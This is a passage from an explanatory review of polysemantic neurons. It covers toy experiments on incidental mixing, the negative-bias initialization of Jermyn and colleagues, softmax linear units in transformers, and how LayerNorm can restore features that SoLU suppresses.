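Kong, Subramanian and colleagues (2025) tested a related form of splitting in *Expand Neurons, Not Parameters*. Their networks had to decide whether at least one of several clauses was true, where each clause was an AND of four inputs that appeared in no other clause. They trained a network with 8 neurons on 8 clauses, replaced each neuron with two that each received half of its inputs, and removed the smallest weights to keep the number of nonzero parameters the same. They then continued training the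 original and split networks. The original reached 78.7% accuracy. Splitting the inputs at random gave 88.7%, and keeping each clause's inputs together gave 99.4%.

Eight neurons are enough for this task, although Kong and colleagues treat the original network as short of neurons. A ReLU neuron with a weight of 1 from each of a clause's four inputs and a bias of −3 outputs 1 if all four are present and 0 otherwise, so one neuron per clause could solve the problem exactly. Training did not find that solution, and the weights showed a clear pattern for only some of the clauses. This looks like mixing without a shortage of neurons, but unlike the pairs in Lecomte and colleagues' network, it coincided with lower accuracy. The test does not isolate the benefit of extra neurons, because splitting also restricted which inputs each neuron could receive. The best version also required knowing the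 clauses in advance, which nobody does for a language model.

### What happens when features occur together

A commenter on *Incidental polysemanticity* objected that the result probably depends on showing the network one feature at a time. Two features with opposite signs on one neuron cancel only when both are present, which never happens during training in this experiment, so sharing the neuron does not increase the loss. The commenter predicted that if features occurred independently, and often enough to coincide, polysemanticity would fall sharply and probably reach zero with enough training.

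The reply was that the assumption does matter but is fairly realistic, because most pairs of unrelated features rarely occur together. Competition between neurons would then usually decide the outcome before the rare coincidences could. The commenter found this plausible but wished the model made the frequency of co-occurrence adjustable.

In *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, Bal (2026) later ran a similar experiment without the L1 penalty. The networks had 20 features and 20 hidden dimensions, and each feature was present independently with a probability between 1% and 100%. After 1,500 training steps, about 8% of features shared dimensions when each was present 5% of the time, and 82% did when each was present 1% of the time. After 8,000 steps, the sharing had disappeared in all three training runs at each setting, and the loss was close to zero.

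This supports the commenter's prediction about overlapping directions, but it doesn't show that the neurons became monosemantic. Bal used a measure similar to Scherlis and colleagues' capacity, which is 1 for features at right angles even if none aligns with the hidden layer's axes. Without an L1 penalty or a hidden ReLU, nothing in training favors that alignment.

The early results also suggest another accidental source of mixing. When each feature is present in 1% of inputs, a given pair occurs together in only one input in 10,000, so training has few chances to separate them. A language model has much rarer features and its training stops at a fixed point, so some of its features might overlap because they have not occurred together often enough during training. Bal's experiment does not test this in language models.

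The L1 penalty could also prevent features from separating. Suppose two features already have opposite signs on one neuron, and each is present, with value 1, with probability p. Tilting one of them by a small angle ε (in radians) towards an unused neuron reduces the expected error by about 2p²ε², but increases the penalty by about λpε. If the tilt is small enough, the penalty grows by more than the error falls. Moving the feature all the way to its own neuron would lower the loss, but the first steps raise it, so gradient descent, which follows the local slope, doesn't move the feature there.

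This obstacle is more serious when the features are rarer. With λ = 0.001 and features present 1% of the time, the loss falls below its starting value once the tilt passes about 3 degrees, which ordinary randomness in training might achieve. With features present 0.01% of the time, the tilt has to reach nearly 80 degrees. So the commenter may be right about common features and the post about rare ones. The calculation assumes that the pair has already formed, and features that often occur together might separate before that.

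Features in real data are not independent, and networks do not always benefit from separating features that occur together. In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained networks to compress lists of the words that appear in internet text. The networks arranged related words so that overlap between those that occurred together helped to reconstruct them. These networks had too few dimensions for all the words, so their mixing was not incidental in Lecomte and colleagues' sense. But the result undermines the assumption that overlap must be harmful when features occur together.

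Limiting activity can even lead a network to combine features because they often appear together. *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs* (2026) concludes that sparse autoencoders mix such features because they must reconstruct their inputs accurately with few active units. A model trained with a strong sparsity penalty faces a similar tradeoff, so whether frequent co-occurrence separates or merges features may depend on the penalty that researchers add to make neurons interpretable.

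### How much mixing in real models is accidental

Incidental polysemanticity is easy to recognize in the toy network because the features are known and most of the neurons are idle. Neither is true of a language model, and it is not known how much of its mixing arises by chance. Shi and colleagues point out that researchers can show a layer holds more features than dimensions by recovering that many features from it. Even then, some of the layer's mixed neurons could be accidental.

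Accidental pairings of features should change when a model is trained from different random starting weights, but such variation does not show that the sharing was avoidable. A shortage of dimensions can make sharing worthwhile while chance still determines which features share. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) compares toy networks with too few dimensions for their features, using ten networks for each setting. For 90 uncorrelated features in 30 dimensions, the angles between particular pairs of features had an average correlation of only 0.17 from one network to another. When the features were correlated across the whole set, the figure was 0.80.

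Counts of polysemantic neurons in language models may be misleading. *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) argues that measures of mixing confuse unrelated concepts with different meanings of the same word. A neuron that responds to "bank" in texts about rivers and in texts about money might just detect the word. It would look polysemantic to anyone who sorted its inputs by meaning, even if neither a shortage of neurons nor an accident of training caused the apparent mixing.

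## Toy networks trained towards one feature per neuron

Training can produce polysemantic neurons even when there are enough neurons for every feature to have its own, so starting training differently might be enough to make neurons more monosemantic. Jermyn, Schiefer and Hubinger (2022) tested this in *Engineering Monosemanticity in Toy Models*, using small networks whose features they chose. They obtained networks in which nearly every feature had its own neuron, with no increase in loss, but a small group of polysemantic neurons always remained.

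### Three tasks with known features

Each example starts as a list f of 512 feature values. A feature is present with probability 1/64, in which case its strength is a random number between 0 and 1, so about eight features are present at a time. A fixed random matrix P compresses the list into 64 numbers, and the network sees only x = Pf. Its input is therefore in superposition from the start, as a residual stream may be. The network has one layer of neurons, usually 1,024 of them:

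h = ReLU(L₁x + b)

y = L₂h

Jermyn and colleagues trained it on three tasks, all with squared error:

- The feature decoder has to output all 512 original values.
- The re-projector has to output Qf, where Q is a second random matrix that compresses the features into 64 numbers in a different way.
- The absolute value calculator receives the difference between two feature lists, compressed by P, and has to output the size of each feature's difference without its sign.

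In these tasks, unlike in Elhage and colleagues' copying task, the ReLU is useful because it can separate features that overlap in the input. Of these tasks, the re-projector is the most like a transformer's MLP layer, since it takes in one compressed vector and outputs another.

Because the features are known, the researchers could present each one alone at full strength and record how every neuron responded. They scored each neuron by

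r = (largest activation for any one feature) / (sum of its activations over all features)

A neuron that responds to only one feature has r = 1, and one that responds equally to two has r = 0.5. The paper counts a neuron as monosemantic if r is above 0.999, a cutoff it describes as arbitrary. This score includes weak responses, which human ratings of a neuron's strongest activations leave out.

### Similar losses, different neurons

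The first experiment changed only the learning rate, which sets the size of each training step. The decoders all reached nearly the same loss, but at low learning rates many neurons were polysemantic. At the highest rate, 503 features had one monosemantic neuron each, five had two, and the remaining four had neurons with r between 0.9 and 0.999. If anything, the more monosemantic networks had a slightly lower loss.

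Most of the polysemantic neurons here responded to most of the 512 features, so this mixing doesn't look like the collisions at initialization that Lecomte and colleagues described, in which two features share a neuron. Jermyn and colleagues could not work out what algorithm the most mixed networks use.

The networks seem to have settled in different local minima, where no small change to the weights lowers the loss. Jermyn and colleagues weakly suspect that no path of equal loss connects these minima. If such a path existed, they would expect the number of monosemantic neurons to keep drifting after the loss stopped falling. The number did keep rising when some features were much rarer than others, but they attribute this to the network still learning the rarest features, which barely affect the average loss.

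### Starting with a negative bias

The monosemantic neurons had moderately negative biases, while the most polysemantic ones had positive biases. This suggested subtracting 1 from every bias before training.

At first, no neuron activates, because the inputs to the neurons are only about 1/8 in size, too small to overcome the negative biases. The network cannot learn, since small changes to its weights have no effect on its output. Jermyn and colleagues therefore applied weight decay, which shrinks a parameter slightly at each step, to the biases alone. The biases rise towards zero until some neurons activate and the network can learn normally. They turned the decay off for the second half of training, so the finished networks minimize only the original loss.

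With this initialization, the decoder became highly monosemantic at every learning rate, and its loss was comparable or slightly lower. In tests with five feature frequencies, 30% to 50% of the neurons, or 0.6 to 1 per feature, became monosemantic when the starting bias was below about −√ε, where ε is the feature frequency. The number dropped quickly for starting biases closer to zero. The re-projector also ended up with roughly one monosemantic neuron per feature.

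The intervention doesn't change which networks have a low loss, so it must work by changing the path of training. A likely reason is that a neuron with a negative bias activates only on inputs that closely match its weights, so its early updates come from few features. Timing also matters, because when features were very rare, the biases decayed before the network had learned much, and the network ended up more polysemantic. The same happened with the absolute value task, which takes longer to learn. On that task, starting with negative biases worked only with slower decay or a high learning rate, even though the more monosemantic networks had a lower loss.

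The usual way to encourage sparse activity is an L1 penalty on the activations. The best network trained this way was about as monosemantic as the one with a negative starting bias, but its task loss was slightly higher. The penalty changes what training minimizes, so a strong penalty hurts performance, while a weak one leaves more neurons mixing features. Decaying the negative bias quickly also leaves more mixing, and decaying it slowly makes training longer. The two methods can be combined.

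The activation function also matters. With GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, the method worked best in a narrow range of starting biases around −1. The researchers also tried softmax linear units, but stopped because the networks behaved too differently.

### The effect of adding neurons

Jermyn and colleagues then varied the number of neurons in the decoder and compared the negative start with an ordinary one.

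| Neurons | Neurons per feature | Loss with the negative start, compared with an ordinary start |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 128 | 0.03 to 0.25 | Indistinguishable |
| 256 to 512 | 0.5 to 1 | Slightly higher |
| More than 512 | More than 1 | Lower |

They conclude that the method can make neurons cleaner without hurting performance, even when there are fewer neurons than features. The results for the narrowest networks support this better than those in the middle row. The method also doesn't eliminate polysemanticity, because with 128 neurons, at least 384 features have no neuron of their own, however clean the neurons are.

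Wider networks had more monosemantic neurons, but widening them beyond one neuron per feature hardly improved the loss. The fraction of monosemantic neurons peaked at about one neuron per feature, although longer training might have raised it in the widest networks.

Each extra neuron in the decoder adds 64 incoming and 512 outgoing weights, so doubling the neurons doubles the computation. Jermyn and colleagues tried to avoid this increase by keeping only a fixed random set of connections, but even modest sparsity raised the loss so much that a smaller dense network did better for the same computation. They later reported preliminary results in which repeatedly replacing the smallest weights with an equal number of new connections during training did much better than keeping the set fixed.

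Extra neurons help only if few features are present at once. Monosemanticity was highest when an average of 16 features were present. When 128 were present, twice the number of input dimensions, almost no neurons were monosemantic.

### Telling a feature from interference

The researchers worked out what the clean decoders do by feeding in one feature at a time and gradually raising its strength. If the feature has a single monosemantic neuron, that neuron's output stays at zero until the strength reaches about 0.4, then rises linearly. The negative bias sets this threshold, which helps because weak signals are more likely to be interference from other features.

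A rough calculation shows why 0.4 is reasonable. Suppose the neuron's weights point along its feature's direction. Random directions in 64 dimensions typically overlap by about 1/8. With eight other features present at random strengths, the combined interference has a standard deviation of about

√(8 × 1/3 × 1/64) ≈ 0.2

where 1/3 is the average squared strength. If the neuron's input then looks like its feature at strength 0.4, the feature is really there only about 5% of the time. At 0.6 the probability is nearly 40%, and at 0.8 it is over 90%. So the best estimate of the feature's strength stays near zero up to about 0.4, climbs steeply, and then stays just below the apparent strength.

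A single ReLU neuron can bend its output only once, so it fits this curve poorly, and some features therefore have two neurons. The second neuron adds a bend at about 0.8, where the feature is almost certainly present, and from there the output closely follows the feature's true strength. The second neuron therefore makes the estimate more accurate rather than just duplicating the first. When Jermyn and colleagues made features four times rarer, interference became less common and the two bends moved down to about 0.3 and 0.6.

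The calculation also shows a limitation of the score r, which tests features one at a time. A single other feature rarely produces enough overlap to cross the threshold, so r can be almost 1. But on ordinary inputs, the combined interference from other features would cross it about 2.5% of the time, while the neuron's own feature is present only 1.6% of the time. By this estimate, most of a monosemantic neuron's activations would be weak responses to interference. These would make the neuron's weak activations hard to interpret, although they would not indicate any particular second feature.

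### The polysemantic neurons that remain

In the decoders that started with a negative bias, exactly 65 neurons had positive biases and responded to many features, whatever the learning rate. The number of such neurons rose with the size of the input, from 33 with 32 input dimensions to 130 with 128.

Together, these neurons slightly raise the output for every feature in proportion to its strength, adding 0.09 to 0.16 for a feature at full strength. This helps because even a weak signal might be real, so the best estimate is never quite zero.

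The positive biases keep these neurons in the range where a ReLU passes its input through unchanged, so the group acts almost exactly like a matrix. This matrix closely resembles a projection, which keeps the part of the feature list that survives compression into 64 dimensions and discards the rest. A projection onto 64 of 512 dimensions returns an average of 64/512, or 0.125, of each feature's strength, which matches the measured range. Shi and colleagues show that, for uncorrelated features of equal variance, such a projection is also the best a purely linear decoder can do.

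Such a matrix needs at least 64 neurons, and having many more doesn't help. Jermyn and colleagues don't explain the extra neuron, but linear algebra suggests a reason. The biases must cancel in the output, or they would add a constant to it. If 64 neurons produce a 64-dimensional output, their outgoing weights are linearly independent, so positive biases cannot cancel. Adding a 65th neuron makes cancellation possible.

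This looks mostly like a separate computation rather than relocated polysemanticity. Nearly every feature already has its own neuron, the group treats all features in much the same way, and its size follows the number of input dimensions rather than the number of features left over. The intervention also didn't push superposition into the input, because P put it there before training began.

Weak features are an exception, because when a feature appears alone at a strength below 0.4, its own neuron outputs zero and only the polysemantic group responds. Strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so someone who monitored only the clean neurons would miss about 40% of a feature's occurrences. Jermyn and colleagues separated the two groups' outputs but did not report the loss without the polysemantic group, which would have shown how much the network relies on it. They also couldn't explain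 the most mixed networks, so it is unclear whether those contain the same linear computation.

### What carries over to language models

Because the features in a toy network are known, Jermyn and colleagues could test things that nobody can yet test in a language model. They could confirm that each of the 512 features had a neuron, so the neurons were not clean merely because the network had dropped features. They could also compare mixed and clean solutions to the same problem. The result proves that a low loss does not always require mixed neurons, at least for sparse, independent features and a squared error.

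Language models instead minimize the negative log probability of the next token, known as cross-entropy. Bricken and colleagues, whose team included Jermyn and Schiefer, argue that this changes the outcome. They consider four equally common features, A to D, of which exactly one is present at a time. Each predicts a different next token, and the network has a single neuron that is either on or off. There are two options:

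- If the neuron activates only for A, the network is always right about A and otherwise guesses among three tokens. The average loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82.
- If the neuron activates for A and B, the network always guesses between two tokens. The loss is ln 2, or about 0.69.

Cross-entropy therefore favors the polysemantic neuron. With squared error, both options have a loss of exactly 0.5. Bricken and colleagues concluded from this argument and their experiments that changes to the architecture cannot make language models fully monosemantic.

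However, the example has fewer neurons than features. A network wide enough to give every feature its own neuron could predict perfectly without sharing neurons between features, so the argument does not rule out monosemantic neurons in such a network. That width is hard to reach. The toy decoder had two neurons per feature and 16 per input dimension, while the small transformer that Bricken and colleagues studied had only four per dimension of its residual stream.

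The features of text may also differ from those in toy models. Gurnee and colleagues note that features of text vary greatly in importance, so the most important might get their own neurons, as they do in toy models with continuous features. They think this is less clear for features that are either present or absent. Even an important feature might share a neuron with rare ones that seldom occur alongside it.

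Jermyn and colleagues call the method fragile because the biases must decay slowly relative to the speed of learning. They suggested setting the decay separately for each neuron, or penalizing biases that are not negative enough. In preliminary tests, the penalty produced more monosemantic networks than ordinary initialization did. *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025), a review of interpretability research, cites the study mainly for its finding that adding neurons reduces polysemanticity but requires more computation, and describes whether to encourage monosemanticity as unsettled.

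Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) later used a similar control on biases in sparse autoencoders, which do minimize squared error. Their method, described in *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, sets a target for how often each neuron should activate. Every 50 training steps, it lowers the bias of neurons that activate too often and raises it for those that almost never do. Jermyn and colleagues had tried adjusting biases by activation frequency in their own networks and found it no better than simple decay. Chen and colleagues proved that a simplified version with a fixed negative bias recovers every feature if the data are sparse sums of features with random directions, the features are about equally common, and the autoencoder is wide enough. On language models with up to 1.5 billion parameters, the full method matched the best existing autoencoders on the tradeoff between sparsity and accuracy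 and found more consistent features across training runs. It produces cleaner units in the autoencoder but leaves the language model's own neurons unchanged.

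## Softmax linear units in language models

The first large attempt to train language models with more monosemantic neurons came shortly before these toy experiments. In June 2022, *Softmax Linear Units*, by Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic, introduced an activation function meant to discourage features from sharing neurons. The team trained transformers with it at sizes up to about 50 billion parameters. In all but the largest model they rated, a person could quickly find one description for the strongest activations of about 60% of the neurons, compared with 35% in ordinary transformers. The team later lost confidence in this measure because it doesn't cover a neuron's weaker activations.

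### Making neurons compete

Many transformers use GELU as the activation function in their MLP layers. It multiplies each number by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends only on that number:

GELU(x) ≈ x · sigmoid(1.7x)

The sigmoid is close to 1 for large positive numbers and close to 0 for large negative ones. Elhage and colleagues replaced it with softmax, which turns a whole list of numbers into positive fractions that add up to 1. The result is the softmax linear unit, or SoLU:

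SoLU(x) = x · softmax(x)

For neuron i, this means

SoLU(x)ᵢ = xᵢ · exp(xᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ)

where the sum runs over all the neurons in the layer. Each neuron's output now depends on the others, and a neuron with a large value pushes the rest towards zero. Barez and colleagues compare this to lateral inhibition, in which active nerve cells suppress their neighbors. Three inputs to a layer of four neurons show the effect.

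| Input | Output of SoLU |
|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) |
| (2, 2, 2, 2) | (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) |
| (4, 1, 4, 1) | (1.9, 0.02, 1.9, 0.02) |

The first two inputs are vectors of length 4, and one is a rotation of the other. SoLU leaves the first almost unchanged but shortens the second to a length of 1. A feature therefore comes through much more strongly if it lies on a single neuron than if it is spread over several. In the third case, the two strong values reduce the weak ones to almost nothing, but they also halve each other, so SoLU suits layers where few features are active at once. The output also grows more than proportionally with a lone value, so doubling that value from 2 to 4 raises its output from 1.4 to 3.8.

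Real layers have thousands of neurons, so a value must be larger to come through without shrinking much. If a layer has 3,072 neurons and all but one are at zero, each zero adds 1 to the softmax denominator. A value of 4 in the remaining neuron then comes out as only 0.07, while 10 comes out as 8.8. Training can adapt by making some values larger or pushing the others below zero.

The models that Elhage and colleagues studied also had an extra layer normalization (LayerNorm) after the SoLU. This let them perform as well as ordinary transformers, whereas without it they performed like models 30% to 50% smaller.

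### The blinded ratings

The team compared SoLU models of 1, 16, 24, 40 and 64 layers with otherwise identical ordinary models. They chose 60 neurons at random from each of the ten models. For each neuron, a rater looked at about 20 snippets, each a few paragraphs long, containing tokens that strongly activated the neuron. Shades of red showed how strongly the neuron activated on each token.

A rater spent one or two minutes on each neuron and marked it as interpretable or not. A neuron counted as interpretable if at least 80% of its strongest activations fit a single rule or category, such as the word "apple" or any phrase about music. The three raters were among the paper's authors, but they saw the neurons in random order and did not know which model each one came from.

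| Model size | Interpretable neurons, ordinary model | Interpretable neurons, SoLU model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 to 40 layers | About 35% | About 60% |
| 64 layers | 33% | 42% |

The raters also judged 60 neurons from a 16-layer model that had the extra LayerNorm but not SoLU, for a total of 660. This model scored about halfway between the other two 16-layer models, so SoLU may not account for the whole improvement.

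With 60 neurons sampled per model, each difference has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. A gain of 25 points is nearly three times that, and similar gains appeared at all four smaller sizes, so sampling error is very unlikely to explain it. At 64 layers, the gain is about five neurons out of 60, which could occur by chance even if SoLU made no difference. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a forum summary of the work, recommends repeating the experiment with a larger sample.

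The raters disagreed about the size of the effect. One found that SoLU raised the fraction of neurons rated interpretable from about 20% to 60%, while the other two found a rise from about 40% to 60%. After discussing the difference, the team had the impression that the first rater had a higher standard and was less willing to ignore weak activations. They suggest that a stricter definition of interpretability might therefore show a larger benefit. But SoLU shrinks weak activations, so a SoLU neuron's weak responses probably looked fainter to the raters than an ordinary neuron's, even if they were just as mixed.

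### The smaller gain at 64 layers

Elhage and colleagues do not know why SoLU helped less in the largest model. They suggest that its neurons may represent more sophisticated concepts, which a rater is less likely to recognize in a minute or two, and the neurons did seem more sophisticated to them. But this should also have made the ordinary 64-layer model's neurons harder to interpret, and their score hardly changed, so the explanation works only if SoLU neurons alone became harder to recognize.

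They also suggest that something about very deep networks, or how training proceeds in them, weakens SoLU's usual effect. The way the team ran its larger models might also matter. These models were too big for one processor, so each processor applied softmax only to its own share of a layer's neurons, and neurons on different processors did not compete. If two processors each handle half of the input (4, 1, 4, 1), the output is about (3.8, 0.05, 3.8, 0.05), and the two strong values no longer weaken each other. But in informal tests, the team found that splitting the layer did not substantially affect interpretability.

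The gain was still large at 12 billion parameters, so it shrank somewhere between 12 billion and 50 billion. One model is too little to establish a trend, but the 50-billion-parameter model is the experiment's only evidence about models of that size or larger.

### Neurons in the SoLU models

The team also explored the SoLU models more freely and found a neuron in the one-layer model that activates on base64 text. They could check this interpretation in a second way, because a neuron in a one-layer transformer affects the output almost directly. They multiplied the neuron's outgoing weights by the matrix that produces the model's predictions to calculate which tokens the neuron makes more likely to come next. The base64 neuron raises the probability of mixed-case strings that rarely occur in words and lowers that of common English words. This evidence doesn't depend on the text snippets,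 but it covers only the neuron's effect on the output, so it can't show everything that activates the neuron.

Early layers of the larger models contained three neurons for the word "die", one each for German, Dutch and Afrikaans. Each activates on the word in its own language but not in the other two or in English. The token is the same in every case, so only the context can distinguish its meanings. In the middle layers, one neuron seems to activate on numbers only when they count people. In the last layer, another activates on the token "st" and makes "rag" more likely to follow, which helps the model produce "stragglers".

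Elhage and colleagues had made almost no progress in understanding the first MLP layers of ordinary models, despite considerable effort. When they switched to SoLU, they found many neurons in those layers easy to understand. But they chose these examples informally and did not search ordinary models in the same way for comparison.

Bricken and colleagues later used a sparse autoencoder to look for features in a one-layer transformer with ordinary ReLU neurons. Like the SoLU model, this one represented base64, but no single neuron matched the feature. The highest correlation between the feature and any neuron was only 0.18, and that neuron also responded to code, HTML labels and parts of web addresses. The two transformers differed in more than their activation functions, so this is not a controlled comparison, but it suggests that SoLU can make one neuron represent a feature that an ordinary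 network spreads over several.

The SoLU models also show why it is hard to give every feature its own neuron by making a network bigger. In several cases, one neuron in a small model seemed to correspond to a group of more specific neurons in a larger one. For example, a neuron for hexadecimal numbers (which use the digits 0 to 9 and the letters A to F) split into neurons for individual characters, such as a "3" in a hexadecimal number. Larger models have more neurons, but they also make finer distinctions that need neurons of their own.

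### Why the strongest activations are a poor guide

After publishing the paper, Elhage and colleagues added a warning that they had become more pessimistic about the ratings. The snippets show only whether a neuron is monosemantic when it activates strongly. The team had hoped that neurons that passed this test would usually be monosemantic in general, but further experiments made them doubt this, at least when researchers try to make the strong activations monosemantic. They now think the measure is probably a poor guide for designing architectures with monosemantic neurons.

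SoLU lets large values on single neurons pass through and shrinks smaller ones. This pushes training to make a neuron's strongest activations cleaner than the rest, which nothing in particular does in an ordinary model. The strongest activations can then improve while the weaker ones don't. If all 20 snippets for a neuron contain base64, the neuron passes the test even if it also activates weakly on thousands of unrelated tokens.

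A neuron's weak activations can look quite different from its strong ones, even in networks not designed to be interpretable. *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons* (2024) describes a neuron in an image network that responds to snow at its highest activations and to dogs at lower ones. Methods that examine only the highest activations miss the response to dogs. Mu and Andreas had found that 31% of the image neurons they studied were polysemantic at their highest activations. *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations* (2023) examined the full range of activations and found that about 85% were polysemantic. The second test is stricter, because a neuron fails if its behavior in any part of the range is unrelated to the rest, but a monosemantic neuron would have to pass it.

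The same pattern appears in units that are much more monosemantic than most neurons. One of the autoencoder features that Bricken and colleagues studied responds to Arabic script, which makes up 0.13% of the training text. Arabic script accounted for 98% of the feature's strongest activations but only 25% of its weakest. A rater who saw only the strongest examples would have thought the feature responded almost exclusively to Arabic script.

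The ratings have a second weakness, which Elhage and colleagues acknowledged from the start. Raters saw text that activated a neuron, but they saw text that fitted the description without activating the neuron only when both occurred in the same snippet. A neuron that seemed to detect music might therefore have detected only some kinds of music. *Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (2025) argues that looking only at highly activating inputs is unreliable for similar reasons. It suggests that this practice helps explain an earlier finding that neurons in BERT, an older language model, looked interpretable on one set of texts but seemed to do something completely different on another.

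A commenter on the forum summary worried that if researchers keep only the designs that look interpretable, they may end up with networks that are just as hard to understand, but whose complications their methods can't detect. SoLU is a mild case, because its designers chose it for its mathematical properties rather than by testing many functions against the ratings. Using the ratings to choose between architectures would make the problem worse.

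The experiment therefore supports only the conclusion that, in models of up to 40 layers, SoLU made a neuron's strongest activations more likely to fit one description. This can still help researchers find features, because a clean set of strong activations may mean that the neuron represents one feature more strongly than any other. But 60% is not an estimate of how many neurons are monosemantic, and the rise from 35% does not establish that mixing decreased. The ratings could have improved just as much if the mixing had moved into weaker activations.

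Bricken and colleagues changed their method to avoid this problem. They divided each unit's activation range, from zero to its maximum, into 11 equal intervals, sampled examples from each and judged each interval against a single overall description. The rater again did not know whether each unit was a neuron or an autoencoder feature. The median neuron scored zero, meaning the rater could not suggest what it represented. These were neurons in a ReLU model, so the result does not indicate how SoLU neurons would have scored.

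### Later studies of SoLU models

Later studies used SoLU models, but none of those described here repeated the comparison with ordinary models across the full range of activations. In *Neuron to Graph*, Foote, Nanda and colleagues (2023) chose a six-layer SoLU model because they expected its neurons to be easier to interpret. Their program builds a graph of the words and contexts that activate a neuron, then uses the graph to predict the neuron's activations on new text.

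For each neuron, they took the 20 texts that activated it most, built the graph from half of them and tested it on the other half. They counted a neuron as active only above half of its maximum, so they would have missed a second feature that produced only weaker responses. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026), a review, reports that the graphs' predictions were accurate for neurons in early layers but gradually less accurate in later ones. It also describes SoLU models as uncommon, which limits the use of tools that depend on them.

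Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, compared SoLU with GELU, but they examined the residual stream instead of the neurons. They used pairs of small models with three and four layers, and joined the early layers of one model to the later layers of the other through a single linear layer. They trained only this linear layer, to translate one model's residual stream into the other's. Wherever they joined the models, the loss was higher when SoLU layers fed into GELU layers than the other way round.

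Brown and colleagues think this suggests that GELU models may carry more useful information in their intermediate layers, and conjecture that SoLU reduces how much a layer can represent. If so, some of the apparent improvement in SoLU neurons might come from representing fewer features. However, joining two identical SoLU models also worked better than joining two identical GELU models, even though a perfect translation was possible in both cases, so some of the difference may come from how hard the connecting layer is to train. They also caution that the result may not hold for much larger models.

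In *Preliminary Steps Toward Investigating the “Smearing” Hypothesis for Layer Normalizing*, Bagiński, Xiang and colleagues (2023) searched a one-layer SoLU model for neurons whose activations were small but whose removal noticeably changed the loss. They found no distinct group of such neurons, but this was a hackathon project, and they warn that they had not checked the results carefully. The search could also miss a feature spread thinly over many neurons, because removing any one of them would have little effect.

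## How mixed features return through normalization layers

Elhage and colleagues suspect that mixing continued in the weak activations that SoLU shrinks, where it would hardly have affected the ratings. LayerNorm enlarges small activations, so the extra LayerNorm after SoLU may have restored the models' performance by letting them use these mixed features. If so, SoLU relocated some of the mixing instead of removing it. This is mathematically possible, but the evidence that it happened is mostly indirect.

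### Performance with and without the extra LayerNorm

In preliminary experiments, transformers with SoLU and no other change performed like ordinary transformers 30% to 50% smaller, and the gap was wider for larger models. With the extra LayerNorm, the gap almost disappeared. Each SoLU model, from 1 layer to 64, performed like an ordinary model 0.95 to 1.05 times its size. The largest, with 50 billion parameters, performed like one 1.01 times its size.

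A 5% change in model size corresponds to a change of about 0.01 in the loss, which ranged from 1.6 to 3 in these models. At that rate, a model that performed like one 30% to 50% smaller would have a loss roughly 0.07 to 0.14 higher. Elhage and colleagues did not tune the training settings for SoLU, so its best performance might be slightly better than they measured.

The two kinds of model also had similar scores on most of the seven tests. SoLU models seemed better at arithmetic and worse on TriviaQA, which asks general-knowledge questions, but the team saw no systematic trend in these differences. Still, a model can lose rare features with little change in its average loss, so the lower TriviaQA score might mean that the SoLU models lost a few features as well as relocating others.

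### Why LayerNorm cancels part of SoLU

LayerNorm takes the list of activations v for one token, subtracts their mean and divides by their standard deviation:

LN(v) = (v − mean(v)) / sd(v)

It then applies a learned scale and shift to each neuron, which don't matter here. Multiplying every activation by the same positive number α multiplies both the top and the bottom of this fraction by α, so

LN(αv) = LN(v)

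SoLU multiplies each neuron's value xᵢ by exp(xᵢ) and divides by a total, Z = Σⱼ exp(xⱼ), that is the same for every neuron in the layer. Dividing by Z is therefore the same as multiplying the whole list by α = 1/Z, and LayerNorm cancels it:

LN(SoLU(x)) = LN(x · exp(x) / Z) = LN(x · exp(x))

(Real implementations add a tiny constant to the standard deviation to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is very slightly inexact.)

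A layer with four neurons shows the effect.

| Input | After SoLU | After LayerNorm |
|---|---|---|
| (4, 0, 0, 0) | (3.8, 0, 0, 0) | (1.73, −0.58, −0.58, −0.58) |
| (1, 1, 0, 0) | (0.37, 0.37, 0, 0) | (1, 1, −1, −1) |
| (1, 1, 4, 0) | (0.04, 0.04, 3.6, 0) | (−0.57, −0.57, 1.73, −0.60) |

The first input represents a feature on one neuron, and the second represents a weaker feature shared between two. The first vector is less than three times as long as the second before SoLU and about seven times as long after it. LayerNorm then gives both a length of exactly 2. A researcher who looked only at the activations between SoLU and LayerNorm would think the shared feature was faint, but the rest of the network receives it as strongly as the first.

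The cancellation holds for any weights, so it applies throughout training. Elhage and colleagues point out that one could train an equivalent model with the activation function x · exp(x) and switch to SoLU afterwards. In a model with the extra LayerNorm, then, dividing by Z changes only the activations before the LayerNorm, which are the ones the team studied, and not what the network learns or outputs. Z differs from token to token, so dividing by it could have changed which snippets the raters saw as a neuron's strongest.

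Neurons still compete in these models, but for other reasons. The factor exp(x) widens the gap between large and small values, and a large activation raises the standard deviation by which LayerNorm divides all the others.

### Two tiers of features

The third input in the table combines the shared feature with a strong feature on the third neuron. When the shared feature is present alone, its two neurons differ from the inactive ones by 2 after LayerNorm. When the strong feature is also present, they differ from the inactive fourth neuron by only 0.03, about 70 times less.

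Elhage and colleagues propose that SoLU models have two tiers of features. First-tier features line up with single neurons and dominate the layer whenever any of them is present. Second-tier features, which the team describes as "smuggled" through SoLU, are spread over many neurons. They have a large effect only when no first-tier feature is present, because LayerNorm then enlarges them.

To test whether mixed features return through LayerNorm, researchers collected text that activated a neuron at many levels, not just its strongest examples, and compared the activations before and after LayerNorm. For neurons that seemed interpretable, many more examples did not fit the neuron's apparent meaning after LayerNorm than before, especially among the weaker activations.

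One researcher on the team then checked a single neuron more carefully. It seemed to respond to the words "left" and "right", particularly when they describe parts of the body. The researcher sorted about a thousand examples from before and after LayerNorm by whether they fitted this description. Among weak activations, unrelated text was much more common after LayerNorm than before it. The researcher knew whether each example came from before or after LayerNorm, so expectations could have influenced the sorting, but the team thought the difference was too striking to be an artifact.

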